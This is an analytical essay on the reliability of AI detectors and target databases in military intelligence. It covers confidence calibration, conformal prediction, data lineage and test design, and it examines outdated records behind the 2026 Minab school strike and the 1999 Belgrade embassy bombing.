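If a model's confidence scores are calibrated, about 20 of 200 detections scored 0.9 should be wrong. If the model is used in a region where only 70 percent of such detections are correct, 60 are wrong, but the screen still shows 0.9. A commander might have chosen 0.9 as the threshold for action because a false alarm does nine times as much harm as a miss. In the new region, detections with that score justify action only if a false alarm does less than about 2.3 times as much harm as a miss.

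Staff can discover a drop this large if they can verify a few local detections. If the scores are calibrated, 20 detections scored at 0.9 would include six or more errors only about 1 percent of the time, so finding 14 correct is a strong sign of miscalibration. Reliably detecting a smaller drop, to 85 percent, would take around 250 checks.

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, measured how poorly calibrated confidence can become on overhead images. They trained a small final stage on top of each of 16 image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, for four classification datasets. On clean images, the encoders built for satellite data averaged 85 percent accuracy and an ECE of 0.03. Simulated cloud cut the average accuracy of all 16 encoders to 34 percent at the third of five strengths and 15 percent at the fifth. Low accuracy is expected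 at the fifth strength, where cloud covers the whole image, but confidence did not fall with it, and ECE ranged from 0.32 to 0.82.

The encoders' calibration ranking on clean images barely predicted their ranking on cloudy ones. A buyer would struggle to find even the clean-image calibration figure, because Lehmann and colleagues audited 152 papers on such models and found none that reported a calibration measure.

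### Temperature scaling and ensembles

Temperature scaling corrects scores after training. Before it gives probabilities, a classifier produces a raw number z for each class, and a formula called softmax turns these into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

Normally T is 1. Engineers run the model on labelled images kept out of training and choose the T that makes the correct labels most probable overall. A T above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together. With two classes and T = 2.6, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.70 and a score of 0.99 becomes 0.85. The classes stay in the same order, so the model's answers don't change.

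*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) popularized temperature scaling after finding that neural networks of the time could become worse calibrated even as they made fewer errors. The method isn't guaranteed to work on new images, because the temperature T is only the best single correction for the images used to fit it. It helps on other images only if the model is overconfident on them to a similar degree. Lehmann and colleagues fitted T on 400 clean images per dataset. Under medium cloud, applying it raised the satellite encoders' average expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.400 to 0.403.

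An ensemble is a group of models whose scores engineers average. The models are trained separately, for example from different random starting weights. For object detectors, software must first match the boxes that different models draw around the same object. *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026) describes grouping overlapping boxes so that the combined score reflects how many models agree. If two of five models mark a launcher at 0.9 and the other three mark nothing, the average is 0.36, counting each blank as zero. This method isn't guaranteed to work either, because it relies on the models making different mistakes on unfamiliar images, so that their disagreement lowers the score.

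The evidence on ensembles is mixed. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight medical, wildlife and everyday image datasets with real changes in conditions. Ensembles were among the most effective ways to keep calibration under those changes, though improving calibration there often worsened it on familiar images. Lehmann and colleagues found that ensembles helped only partly under medium cloud and, for one encoder, made calibration worse under full cloud. The five members of each ensemble shared one encoder and differed only in the final stage, so they all worked from the same distorted numbers. I suspect this explains part of the difference between the two studies, and it is a reason to ask a supplier what the members of an ensemble have in common.

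### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a list of possible answers instead of a corrected score. The usual version, which *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) sets out, works as follows:

1. Keep n labelled examples out of training.
2. For each one, calculate how badly the model did, for instance 1 minus its score for the correct class.
3. Sort these values from smallest to largest and take number k, where k is (n + 1) × (1 − α) rounded up and α is the tolerated error rate.
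4. For a new image, list every class whose value is no larger than that one.

With 199 examples and α = 0.1, k is 180. If the 180th value is 0.85, the list includes every class with a score of at least 0.15. A vehicle that scores 0.6 for launcher, 0.3 for fuel truck and 0.1 for crane gets the list "launcher, fuel truck".

The list is guaranteed to contain the correct class at least 90 percent of the time, however poor the model is, though a poor model produces long lists. The guarantee holds if the new vehicle comes from the same population as the 199 examples. Its value is then equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking, and in 180 of them the list includes the correct class.

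The guarantee therefore depends on the new data resembling the calibration data. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), four of five kidney disease models met the target of including the right answer in their lists 90 percent of the time for patients from the original source. For patients from another source, each model's lists contained the right answer less than 25 percent of the time. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) showed that a change in how common each class is can also break the guarantee. An armed force would face this problem if it calibrated a model on a test set with many launchers and then used it to search a province where launchers are rare.

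Even when the guarantee holds, it is an average. If 95 of 100 vehicles are trucks and 5 are launchers, lists that always include "truck" and never "launcher" are right 95 percent of the time but wrong about every launcher. Engineers can calibrate each class separately if they have enough labelled launchers. For detectors, *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) distinguishes averages over images from averages over objects. If a detector finds the single launcher in each of nine images and misses all 11 in a tenth, it succeeds on 90 percent of images but finds only 45 percent of launchers.

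*Multi-source conformal prediction* (Hore, Chatterjee and Choudhury, 2026) adapts the method to satellite images from five world regions. For each new image, the software picks the region whose images resemble it most and gives more weight to similar calibration examples. With 62 types of facility and a 90 percent target, the lists contained the right type 88.6 percent of the time and had a median length of about seven types. The lists for Asia and Europe were longer but contained the right type less often.

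A list of seven facility types that includes both a school and a military site is a useful warning, but it can't support a strike. The test images came from the same five regions as the calibration images. The method also assumes that images that look alike are equally likely to show a given type of facility wherever they were taken. Walled compounds may mostly be schools in one country and barracks in the next, which would break that assumption even if the images looked the same.

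Local labels help here too. *Conformal Prediction for Spatially Dependent Data via Sequential Whitening* (2026) predicted readings at monitoring stations and held out whole US states. All four methods it compared missed their coverage target in those states. But when it used half the stations in each region to estimate how far coverage would fall, the estimate was within one percentage point for two of three groups of regions.

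### EO-Jev's probabilities

A language model that writes "the building is destroyed" gives no usable confidence figure. EO-Jev, which Abouelhadid and colleagues adapted to satellite images, belongs to a newer class called decision models. It takes an image, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option in a single pass. Training pushed these probabilities towards the correct answers. For graded questions such as damage levels, it penalised grades far from the correct one more than neighbouring ones.

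The researchers measured ECE in 30 test settings from 23 public benchmarks. For 18 settings, the training data included other images from the same dataset. EO-Jev's ECE was significantly lower than that of d3-flash, the general model it came from, in 17 settings and significantly higher in five. Three of the largest improvements were:

| Task | d3-flash, ECE | EO-Jev, ECE | EO-Jev, percent correct |
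|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the type of scene (WHU-RS19) | 0.105 | 0.009 | 98.3 |
| Grading damage to buildings (xBD) | 0.168 | 0.050 | 65.1 |
| Noticing that an object is absent (VHM) | 0.254 | 0.062 | 74.0 |

EO-Jev is wrong about a third of the time on damage but is still fairly well calibrated. On SIRI-WHU, another scene dataset, it is more accurate, at 76.8 percent, but overconfident by 12 to 14 percentage points. Some specialist models were far worse calibrated. RSThinker, the strongest specialist at counting, had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.712 on one counting test, so its probabilities there were close to worthless.

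EO-Jev was overconfident in all five settings where its calibration got worse, and it had not trained on images from most of the datasets involved. In two of the five, it tended to answer "yes" when asked whether an object was present, which would mean a confident false alarm if the question were about a launcher. Temperature scaling for each task might fix much of the overconfidence, but Abouelhadid and colleagues have not tried it. They also left out radar images.

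They propose that software accept EO-Jev's answer when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise pass the question to an analyst, but they have not tested this under changed conditions. Lehmann and colleagues tested deferral with their own models. On clean images, setting aside the least confident 10 percent of answers raised accuracy on the rest. This benefit shrank to nothing as the cloud thickened, because the models also gave wrong answers with high confidence. An alarm based on the image itself may be a better trigger for calling an analyst than the model's confidence.

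### Combining scores from several sources

Once detections reach the shared map, fusion software or a person has to combine them. Bayes' rule does this with odds:

odds after = odds before × L1 × L2

L1 is the probability that the first source reports a launcher when one is present, divided by the probability that it reports one when none is present. L2 is the same ratio for the second source.

A source that only repeats another adds no evidence, as with the informant who had only seen last week's satellite picture. One that partly copies another adds some, but less than an independent source would. Suppose half of the candidate sites hold launchers, and two sources each give a site a calibrated score of 0.8. The probability that the site holds launchers is 94 percent if the sources err independently, 80 percent if the second always copies the first, and 86 percent if it copies half of the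 time and is independent otherwise.

Combining detections also magnifies miscalibration. Two independent detections at 0.9 confidence give combined odds of 81 to 1, or one error in 82. If such detections are really correct only 70 percent of the time, the true odds are about 5.4 to 1, or roughly one error in six. The actual risk of error is then about 13 times what the screen shows. Lane cites the combining of several systems as one of the main reasons to measure calibration.

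Averaging the scores is a cautious alternative. It is right when one source copies the other, but it ignores the added support from an independent sensor. Staff have to know where each report came from to choose between the two rules. A language model can make those origins harder to trace if it writes two summaries of one detection and a third document cites both.

### From a number to a coloured box or a phrase

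If a display colours every detection scored above 0.8 green, scores of 0.81 and 0.99 look the same. When scores are calibrated, detections scored 0.81 are wrong 19 times as often as those scored 0.99. An officer whose decision requires 95 percent confidence can't tell from the colour which green detections qualify.

People also interpret the same verbal expressions of probability differently. Sherman Kent, who led the CIA's estimates office, described this in his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*. A 1951 estimate had called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Kent had meant a chance of about 65 percent, but the colleagues who had agreed to the wording had meant anything from 20 to 80 percent.

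Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), the US standard for intelligence analysis, assigns numerical ranges to words of probability. In its 2015 text, "likely" means 55 to 80 percent, "very likely" 80 to 95 percent and "almost certain" 95 to 99 percent. For readers who know these ranges, this largely solves the problem Sherman Kent described, in which people take the same word to mean different probabilities. But converting a model's score of 0.71 to "likely" still loses precision, because the word covers a range of 25 percentage points.

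ICD 203 also separates likelihood (the chance that something is true) from confidence (the strength of the evidence and reasoning behind that judgement). It prohibits putting both in the same sentence, because readers mix them up. In these terms, a detector's "confidence score" is a statement of likelihood, so an analyst who reports a score of 0.9 as "high confidence" changes its meaning. If nobody has tested the detector in the region being analysed, the correct wording is "very likely", followed by a separate sentence giving low confidence and the reason.

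Suppose one detector was right in 7 of 10 local checks and another in 700 of 1,000. The likelihood is 70 percent for both, but the standard error is about 14 points for the first and 1.4 for the second. A few more checks could change the first figure a lot, so further checks are more useful for that detector. But ICD 203 sets no numerical scale for confidence levels. People can later compare a set of "likely" judgements with what happened, but they have no equivalent test for "moderate confidence".

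### Whether showing uncertainty improves decisions

People probably decide better when they can see how sure a system is, and one experiment with pilots supports this. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots fly simulated approaches with an aid that diagnosed ice on the aircraft. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw its confidence change from moment to moment. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and was more likely to reverse a response that wasn't working.

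Radiologists' work is closer to that of imagery analysts, and the result for them was less encouraging. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) tested whether seeing an AI model's probabilities improved professional radiologists' diagnoses from chest X-rays. On average it did not. The probabilities improved diagnoses when the model was confident but worsened them when it was uncertain. The radiologists gave the model too little weight compared with their own reading. They also treated the two as independent, although both came from the same X-ray, which is another case of the double-counting error.

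The results may be explained by how easily each person can act on low confidence. A pilot can try something else and watch what the aircraft does, but a radiologist who sees a probability of 0.5 learns nothing new about the patient and has no quick way to check the prediction. An analyst is more like the pilot when a drone is available and more like the radiologist when working from a single old image. Both experiments used far smaller and better-defined decisions than target development, so they are only a rough guide to it.

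The displayed confidence score also has to be accurate. When Lehmann and colleagues simulated cloud cover, a confidence display would have given analysts the most false reassurance when the models were failing. A safer display might show the model's local record next to the score, such as "0.9; 14 of 20 checked detections correct in this region", or state that nobody has checked any detections there.

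## Currency and lineage: whether the data still describe the site

Data about a site are current if nothing that matters to the decision has changed there since a sensor collected them. Age is only a rough guide. A ten-year-old image of a dam may still be good enough to locate the dam, while a two-hour-old image of a truck-mounted launcher may already be useless. Currency also differs from accuracy, because an outdated record may have been correct when written.

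Even slow changes in use can leave many outdated records on a long list. Suppose that 1 percent of military buildings change their use each year. After ten years, each record has about a 90 percent chance (0.99^10) of still being right, but a list of 1,000 contains about 96 that are out of date. If one in twenty of those buildings now holds a school or a clinic, the list includes about five schools and clinics. Better detectors won't remove them, because the original detections were correct.

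### Three ages

The age of a target record depends on three dates: when the satellite took the image, when a person or model last interpreted an image of the site, and when somebody last edited the database entry.

Suppose a satellite photographed the launcher garrison last week, an analyst last judged the main building to be a barracks using a 2014 image, and a clerk corrected the building's coordinates in 2025. A screen that shows "last updated 2025" is accurate, but the judgement about the building's use is twelve years old. If an analyst examines the 2014 image again this morning, her interpretation is hours old, but it still describes the building as it was in 2014.

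A claim is as current as the newest image in which somebody checked it, so the object, its location and its use each need their own date.

A model can make an outdated record look current even when it works correctly. For example, a detector may correctly mark a large building at a garrison's coordinates in an image from last week. Software then matches the detection to the target record and updates a field called "last seen". The detector identified only a building, and nobody has checked whether soldiers still live there, but the user sees a week-old confirmation next to the word "barracks". If the building became a clinic six years ago, each new image will falsely confirm that it is still a barracks.

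### What the lineage of a record must include

Lineage is the recorded history of a data item: its source, date, processing steps, model version and human edits. A digital signature can show that an image came from a certain satellite, but lineage also has to cover what people and models concluded from the image. Good lineage lets a user see that a record is out of date before acting on it, but doesn't make the record current.

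| What the record carries | What a user can then see |
|---|---|
| Date, sensor and file number of every image behind it | The age of the evidence, and where to find it |
| Who or which model version interpreted each image, when, and with what score | The age of the judgement, and whether a newer model might differ |
| Separate claims about object, place and use, each with its original "probably" | Which claims have support and how strong it is |
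| Date of the last check of each claim, and the image examined | Whether somebody looked again or only saved the file again |
| The other records from which it derives | Whether two matching entries are really one |
| Notes and disagreements, including those in other systems | Doubts that never changed the main entry |
| An expiry date and a responsible office | When the record needs another check, and by whom |

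Most of this takes little space to store, but old entries are a problem because nobody may know which image an analyst used in 1995. The sensible course is to mark the origin as unknown and treat the claim as unverified, rather than fill in the date on which a clerk copied the entry into a new database, which would make the entry look decades newer.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, an air strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. According to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026), NPR confirmed that a preliminary Pentagon investigation found the United States responsible. The Pentagon had not named the causes by 22 November, according to 72news.ru (2026), a Russian site drawing on *The Atlantic*. Outsiders therefore rely on satellite images, witnesses and unnamed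 officials, which are not equally reliable.

The images are the firmest evidence, because several organisations examined them and broadly agree. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says that in 2013 the school building and a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), Iran's parallel military force, were part of the same compound. The Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026) reports that a wall went up between them in 2015 and that separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016. A play area is visible on Google Earth as early as 2017. Straight Arrow News' *Report finds targeting mistake led to US strike on Iran girls’ school* says that by 2016 the watchtowers were gone and the school had three public entrances and a sports field. In 2022, more walls went up around what is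 now a clinic in the same complex.

The school was still connected to the Guard. It was one of more than 30 schools with the same name for children from families with close ties to the Guard or other state institutions, although local children attended too, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). A database entry that linked the building to the Guard could therefore have remained partly true even after its description of the building's use became false.

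In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The tool was not linked to the official database from which the US military develops targets, so the information never reached commanders. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports this, citing the *Los Angeles Times*. A US official also told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the school as early as seven years before the strike and that target developers did not know this. The two reports may share a source, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent reports would be.

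According to The Decoder, officials reviewed the building several times after that, but nobody updated the database. It also cites a *New York Times* report that the imagery behind the strike was seven years old. If that is right, the image dated from about 2019 and already showed the wall, the entrances and the play area. In that case, the image was recent enough to show that the building was a school, but the interpretation was out of date. CNN's sources said that much of the intelligence behind the opening targets, including the data on the neighbouring base, was more than ten years old. The two accounts could both be true if an old judgement remained attached to a newer image.

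### Why nobody corrected the record

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains the US target database. Each entry has a number and an agency responsible for keeping it up to date. A person familiar with the process told the Washington Post that the agency responsible for the school's entry was probably either DIA or the intelligence staff of US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East. Nobody could say which, and from outside that looks like a failure of lineage. The New York Times (2026) reported that Iran's navy had also not been a top priority for DIA, which concentrated on Iranian missiles, China and North Korea.

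The central database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its intended replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. The Decoder reports that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the authoritative one, and that target data used in Syria in the mid-2010s were sometimes 10 or 20 years old. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting, told The Intercept (2026) that operations commonly relied on outdated imagery. Minab was therefore probably not a rare lapse in an otherwise current database.

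It isn't certain how the record listed the building. In March one person told the Washington Post that it was a factory and an approved target. Another mentioned an arms depot in the same area and did not know whether the school had been mistaken for it. Later accounts describe an IRGC naval facility. There was more time to check the later accounts, but only the entry itself, with its edit history, could confirm what the building was listed as.

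A separate check, the Pentagon's no-strike lists of protected places such as schools, hospitals and mosques, might have caught the error. Bryant told the Associated Press that staff already knew the lists were outdated, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts to the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, where Bryant had worked, ended its effort to update them. The administration removed around 90 percent of the roughly 200 people who worked on reducing civilian harm across the armed forces, according to ProPublica's reporting in Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. CENTCOM's team shrank from ten people to one, though the command later refilled a few posts.

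The target record was already wrong before the cuts, since the school had opened years earlier and the missed note dated from 2019. The cuts may explain why the error was not caught in time, but nobody has shown that a full team would have updated the school's entry.

### Warnings, coordinates and the first day

On 7 July CNN reported, citing three people familiar with the matter, that the Pentagon's target-development platform had issued alerts about records that needed re-verification and that senior commanders had set them aside (summarised in Aydogan, 2026, *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran*). Analysts refreshed mobile and higher-threat sites first and had not reached every fixed site when the war began. A later CNN report, Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, says that two of the sources gave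 "expediency" as the commanders' reason and that all this contributed directly to the strike.

This is the most important claim about the causes, and it rests on three unnamed people. If it is true, the software had identified the general problem and people overrode it. They may not have seen a warning about a school, though, because an alert that a record is ten years old looks the same whether the building is still a barracks or now holds classrooms. A US official told Cohen more broadly that the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. Both accounts could be true, because commanders could have bypassed an alert about a record that others had neglected for a decade.

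Refreshing mobile sites first makes sense if the aim is to hit the target, because a launcher may leave within hours. But a missile aimed at an outdated launcher position usually lands in an empty field, whereas a strike based on an outdated building record can kill whoever has moved in. A ranking by expected harm to civilians would therefore have put old records of buildings in towns much higher.

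A person familiar with the preliminary findings said CENTCOM used coordinates based on outdated DIA data, according to *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*, an Associated Press story published by WRTV. Two sources told Reuters (2026) that the people preparing the target files seemed to have used out-of-date intelligence. The phrase "outdated coordinates" is slightly misleading, since the building had not moved. It now seems most likely that the coordinates were precise but the description attached to them was wrong. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treats the use of such old intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions.

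US procedure includes an optional step, target vetting, which checks the intelligence behind a target. The Decoder reports that a former senior intelligence official considered it unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but it remains unclear whether this building was vetted.

At about 9:40 that Saturday morning, news came that bombs were falling on Tehran, and the school's staff began calling parents to collect their children. State media announced the closure of all schools at 10:15. The provincial governor said the strike happened at about 10:45, but one father told the *Washington Post* that he arrived at around 11:20 and was waiting outside the school when the first missile hit. The Associated Press reported that munitions struck at least five buildings in the compound, but it could not establish how many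 munitions hit the school. Eight munitions experts who reviewed a video for the *Post* thought it appeared to show a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting a nearby building. The US Navy fires Tomahawks, and neither Iran nor Israel has them.

Maven, which includes Claude, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to earlier reports that The Decoder cites. By 11 March CENTCOM had hit 5,500 targets, an average of about one every three minutes for twelve days. At that rate nobody could have researched each site again just before the strike. But the school had been in use for about a decade, and many people had spent months planning the war. Re-examining 1,000 fixed targets at one hour each would take 25 analysts one 40-hour week. The pace of the first day therefore explains why nobody caught the mistake that morning, but is a much weaker explanation for why it wasn't caught earlier.

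Counts of the dead differ. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian harm, has identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and puts the total between 157 and 168. Drop Site News counted at least 156 dead, including 120 children. Iranian state media reported around 150 dead the day after the strike, and on 11 March the Washington Post cited them for a count of at least 175. The Associated Press gives 168 as the state media's total, while CNN gives it as the number of children killed, in addition to 14 adults, so one of the two may have misread the figure. The Airwars figures are the best available because they are based on named individuals.

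### Whether a model chose the school

No published evidence shows that a model chose the school. *The Washington Post* reports that Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them while the United States planned its strikes on Iran, but it does not say that Maven did so for this building. Hundreds of locations were added to the target list in the weeks before the war, and the *Post*'s sources did not know whether the school was among them. A former senior defence official told the paper he would be surprised if the site was not already on a list, because the United States had planned for such a war for decades. If the site was already listed, that would explain the strike without any contribution from AI.

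Investigators examined whether AI was to blame, according to The New York Times, which also reports that Claude helps to identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. *Kill Chain* (Baker, 2026) argues that the public debate about whether Claude had selected the school missed the point, because the targeting ran on Maven. Maven does deserve more attention than Claude, but it displays and ranks what other databases supply. Shifting the question from Claude to Maven therefore still leaves out those databases, which are the oldest part of the system.

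Bloomberg's September investigation goes furthest in blaming AI. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises its findings as outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. A later Bloomberg story, published in The Straits Times as *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, also lists "an over-reliance on artificial intelligence" among the causes, but doesn't explain who relied on AI or for what.

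In CNN's account, officers dismissed a correct warning from software, which is disuse. In Bloomberg's, they relied on software too much, which is misuse. Both could have happened, perhaps in different offices. Officers might, for example, have assumed that Maven would catch outdated records. That would have been a mistake unless somebody had built that check into the system, and it isn't among the tasks the *Post* describes for Maven, which are suggesting, locating and ranking targets. A ranking can also add false reassurance, because a site near the top of a new list looks as though somebody has recently thought about it.

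Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the *Washington Post* that supplying a model with current and accurate data is the biggest challenge. He told the *Los Angeles Times* that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade

Outdated databases led to a similar disaster before machine learning was used in targeting. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. According to Straight Arrow News, the CIA had supplied wrong targeting data because of outdated maps and poor intelligence techniques.

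The intended target was a Yugoslav arms procurement agency a few hundred metres away. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, explained the mistake to Congress that July. An officer knew the agency's street address and estimated its position from house numbers on other streets, a method too crude for aiming a bomb. The embassy had moved in 1996, but none of the databases for checking targets contained its correct location. Reviewers therefore compared a wrong position with an outdated list of protected sites and found no conflict. One intelligence officer doubted that the building was the agency and told colleagues, but the strike went ahead.

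In Belgrade, the CIA knew what it wanted to hit but had the wrong location, while in Minab the location was apparently right but the description of its use was wrong. In both cases, the checks relied on data with the same weakness as the target file, and one person's correct doubt never reached the people who needed it. The embassy was the only target the CIA nominated in the whole campaign, so the number of targets can't have caused the Belgrade error.

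People working from databases made this kind of mistake in Belgrade without AI, but AI may still have made a difference in Minab. If a fixed share of records is outdated, a system that lets a headquarters process ten times as many targets will lead to ten times as many such mistakes, unless record checks speed up too.

### Remedies

A record can carry an expiry date, after which staff may not use it until somebody checks it again. The date should depend on how fast such sites change and how sure the analyst was at first. If the chance that a building has kept its use falls by 1 percent a year, and a decision requires at least 95 percent confidence, a record that was certain when new expires after about five years. One that was only 97 percent certain expires after two, because 0.97 × 0.99² is about 0.95. For a launcher that moves on half of all days, even a record that was certain when new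 expires in less than two hours.

Any such limit would have flagged the Minab record if its judgement was about a decade old. But CNN reported that the platform already had such alerts and that commanders bypassed them. An expiry date would have prevented the strike only if it had removed the building from the strike list until an analyst recorded which image she had examined and what she now thought the building was. Requiring her to name the image matters because officials had reportedly reviewed the site several times without changing the entry.

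Checking each of 5,000 fixed sites every two years, at two hours per check, would take 5,000 hours a year, or about three full-time analysts. The military consequence is harder to accept, because genuine targets would drop off the list at the start of a war if nobody had rechecked them in time. Commanders will want an override, but if it takes only one click, the block will be no more effective than a warning.

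Change-detection software could compare every listed site with new images each month and send visible changes to an analyst. If 2 percent of 5,000 monthly comparisons produced false alarms and each took half an hour to clear, analysts would spend 50 hours a month on them. NGA already buys change detection from companies, so the added cost may be modest.

Whether this would have caught the changes at Minab depends on the starting image. A comparison with 2013 would have shown a new wall, new entrances and a sports field. A comparison with 2019 would have missed all of these because they were already there, but it might have flagged the clinic's walls in 2022, which could have led an analyst to look at the whole compound. The software should therefore compare new images with the image used for the last judgement about a site's use, not only with the previous month's. It will still miss a barracks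 that becomes a clinic without any outside building work.

Linking the 2019 note to the target record would address the reported failure most directly. It would probably have caught the error at Minab, provided that the note appeared on the record itself and not in a separate tab that people could overlook. The delays to MARS suggest that replacing the whole database is slow and expensive. A narrower link could come sooner. Whenever an analyst wrote "school", "clinic" or "mosque" in any intelligence tool, software would search for target records within 200 metres of the site and suspend them until somebody resolved the conflict.

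Links between databases also spread errors. When one database copies a phrase such as "naval facility" from another, the copy can look like a second source. Each copy therefore needs a record of its lineage.

Some targeting experts want software to compare target lists with public services such as Google Maps, according to The Decoder. The school had a public website, and Reuters found archived copies of it, so a search of open sources could well have flagged it. Such searches are inexpensive, but typing target coordinates into a company's website would reveal where an attack might come. The armed forces would instead have to search a downloaded copy and update it regularly. An opponent could also label a barracks as a school on a public map, so a match should prompt a further check, not determine whether the site is a target.

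The Washington Post examined satellite imagery of the Minab complex from about 15 minutes before the reported time of the strike. The imagery showed the complex undamaged, and the skies were clear that morning. Nobody has reported that American targeting staff saw this imagery, but if they had, its value would have depended on the question they asked. An analyst asked to confirm that the building was still standing would have said yes, while one asked what the building was now could have used the wall, the separate entrances and the sports field as evidence.

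Checking whether the data still describe a fixed building doesn't require an image from the final minutes before a strike, so staff could spread the work over the weeks before a war. At 15 minutes each, 1,000 targets would take 250 hours, plus time for the satellite passes. A last-minute image adds information about who is present, but cloud may block the view, and in a campaign with a strike every three minutes, few people would have time to study it. In Belgrade, even a perfect image might have shown only another office building, so correcting the embassy's address in the database would have been the better safeguard.

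## Validation and accreditation

The officers who reviewed the Belgrade target checked it against an outdated list that couldn't reveal the mistake. A test of a model can have the same flaw. Engineers can run it as planned and get a good score that has no bearing on the decision someone later makes using the model.

Verification means checking that a model meets its specification, and validation means checking that it is fit for its intended use. Accreditation is an authority's formal finding that a model was developed and tested well enough for a stated use. Monitoring means checking that this finding still holds once the model is in service. The Pentagon has long used the first three terms for simulations. Its Instruction 5000.61 ties accreditation to a specific purpose, so a description of a model as accredited is incomplete unless it names that purpose.

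### Meeting the specification and failing the user

Suppose headquarters wants to know whether any of the ten launchers at a garrison have left, but the supplier's contract requires a detector that finds at least 90 percent of launchers in the open, with hardly any false alarms. Testers confirm that the detector finds 90 percent, so it passes verification.

If a detector with 90 percent recall misses each of ten launchers independently, the chance that it counts all ten on a given day is 0.9^10, or 35 percent. If no launcher moves for two days, the two daily counts agree only 31 percent of the time. In another 34 percent of cases the second count is lower, which looks as though a launcher has left. For a 95 percent chance that both counts are complete, recall would have to be about 99.7 percent. The specification was wrong for this use, and more testing against it wouldn't have revealed the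 mistake.

Real misses are less independent than this. If a tree hides one parking bay, the detector will miss that launcher on both days and the counts will agree more often. To find out how much more often, testers need to run the detector on pairs of images of the same yard, some with a departure and some without, and count how often it gives headquarters the right answer.

Todd Bacastow, a geographer at Penn State, makes the same point about whole systems in *Partnering on AI Standards in GEOINT*. He writes that it is no longer enough for parts of a system to meet technical standards, and that users need a measure of how well AI serves the mission. One possible measure is agreement with expert analysts, but he doubts that users always want this, because what experts accept as true is often provisional.

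### What a test must contain

Test images have to come from places and dates the model hasn't seen, so engineers should set aside whole sites and whole months before training starts. Setting aside random image squares isn't enough, for the reason Imtiaz and colleagues gave about neighbouring pixels. Some test images should be new in both place and date, because the gap between regions in *WILDS* appeared only when the year changed too.

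The test also needs hard negatives, objects that resemble the target but are something else, such as a crane lorry that looks like a launcher or a walled school that looks like a barracks. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, NGA's director in 2024, called telling combatants from non-combatants "one of the hardest things we do in targeting", according to Breaking Defense's *NGA slates $700M for AI data labeling; launches standard model push* (2024). A random sample of vehicles or buildings contains few hard negatives. Suppose a detector wrongly marks 30 percent of crane lorries but only 0.1 percent of other civilian vehicles. In a district where 2 percent of civilian vehicles are crane lorries, its false-positive rate is 0.7 percent. At a port where they make up 20 percent, the rate is 6.1 percent. If testers report error rates separately for crane lorries and other civilian vehicles, a user can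 calculate the port's rate before using the detector there.

A random sample can contain too few examples of a rare class to measure recall. With one launcher per 2,000 other vehicles, for example, a random sample of 3,000 vehicles contains only one or two launchers. Testers therefore have to seek out images of launchers, and then use the real base rate when they calculate precision.

Developers shouldn't have access to the test images, because even an honest team that sees its test scores often enough will start to optimise for them. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) opened a voluntary programme that keeps test data in a closed environment and scores models on data their developers have not seen, according to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026). Its first three tasks cover quantum science, genomics and public safety, so they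 don't test whether a model can identify launchers, but the same arrangement would suit that test.

Keeping test images secret doesn't make a test reliable if the model helped produce the labels. In MeriTalk's *NGA Official Details AI Blueprint to Operationalize AI Across Agency*, Rear Admiral Michael Baker of NGA described a cycle in which computer vision processes images first and helps analysts choose which ones to look at. The analysts add observations, which NGA feeds back into its AI systems. This is an efficient way to train a model, but testing it on the resulting labels can overstate its recall. If the model finds 80 of 100 launchers, and analysts who look mainly where it points find five of the other 20, the labels will contain 85 launchers. The model's recall will then appear to be 80/85, or 94 percent, when it is really 80 percent. For the test, people have to label some images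 without seeing the model's output.

In 2024 NGA planned a labelling contract with an expected ceiling of more than $700 million, according to Federal News Network's *NGA to launch $700M data labeling competition* (2024). Spending even a small part of that on separate labellers for test images would make testing much more independent.

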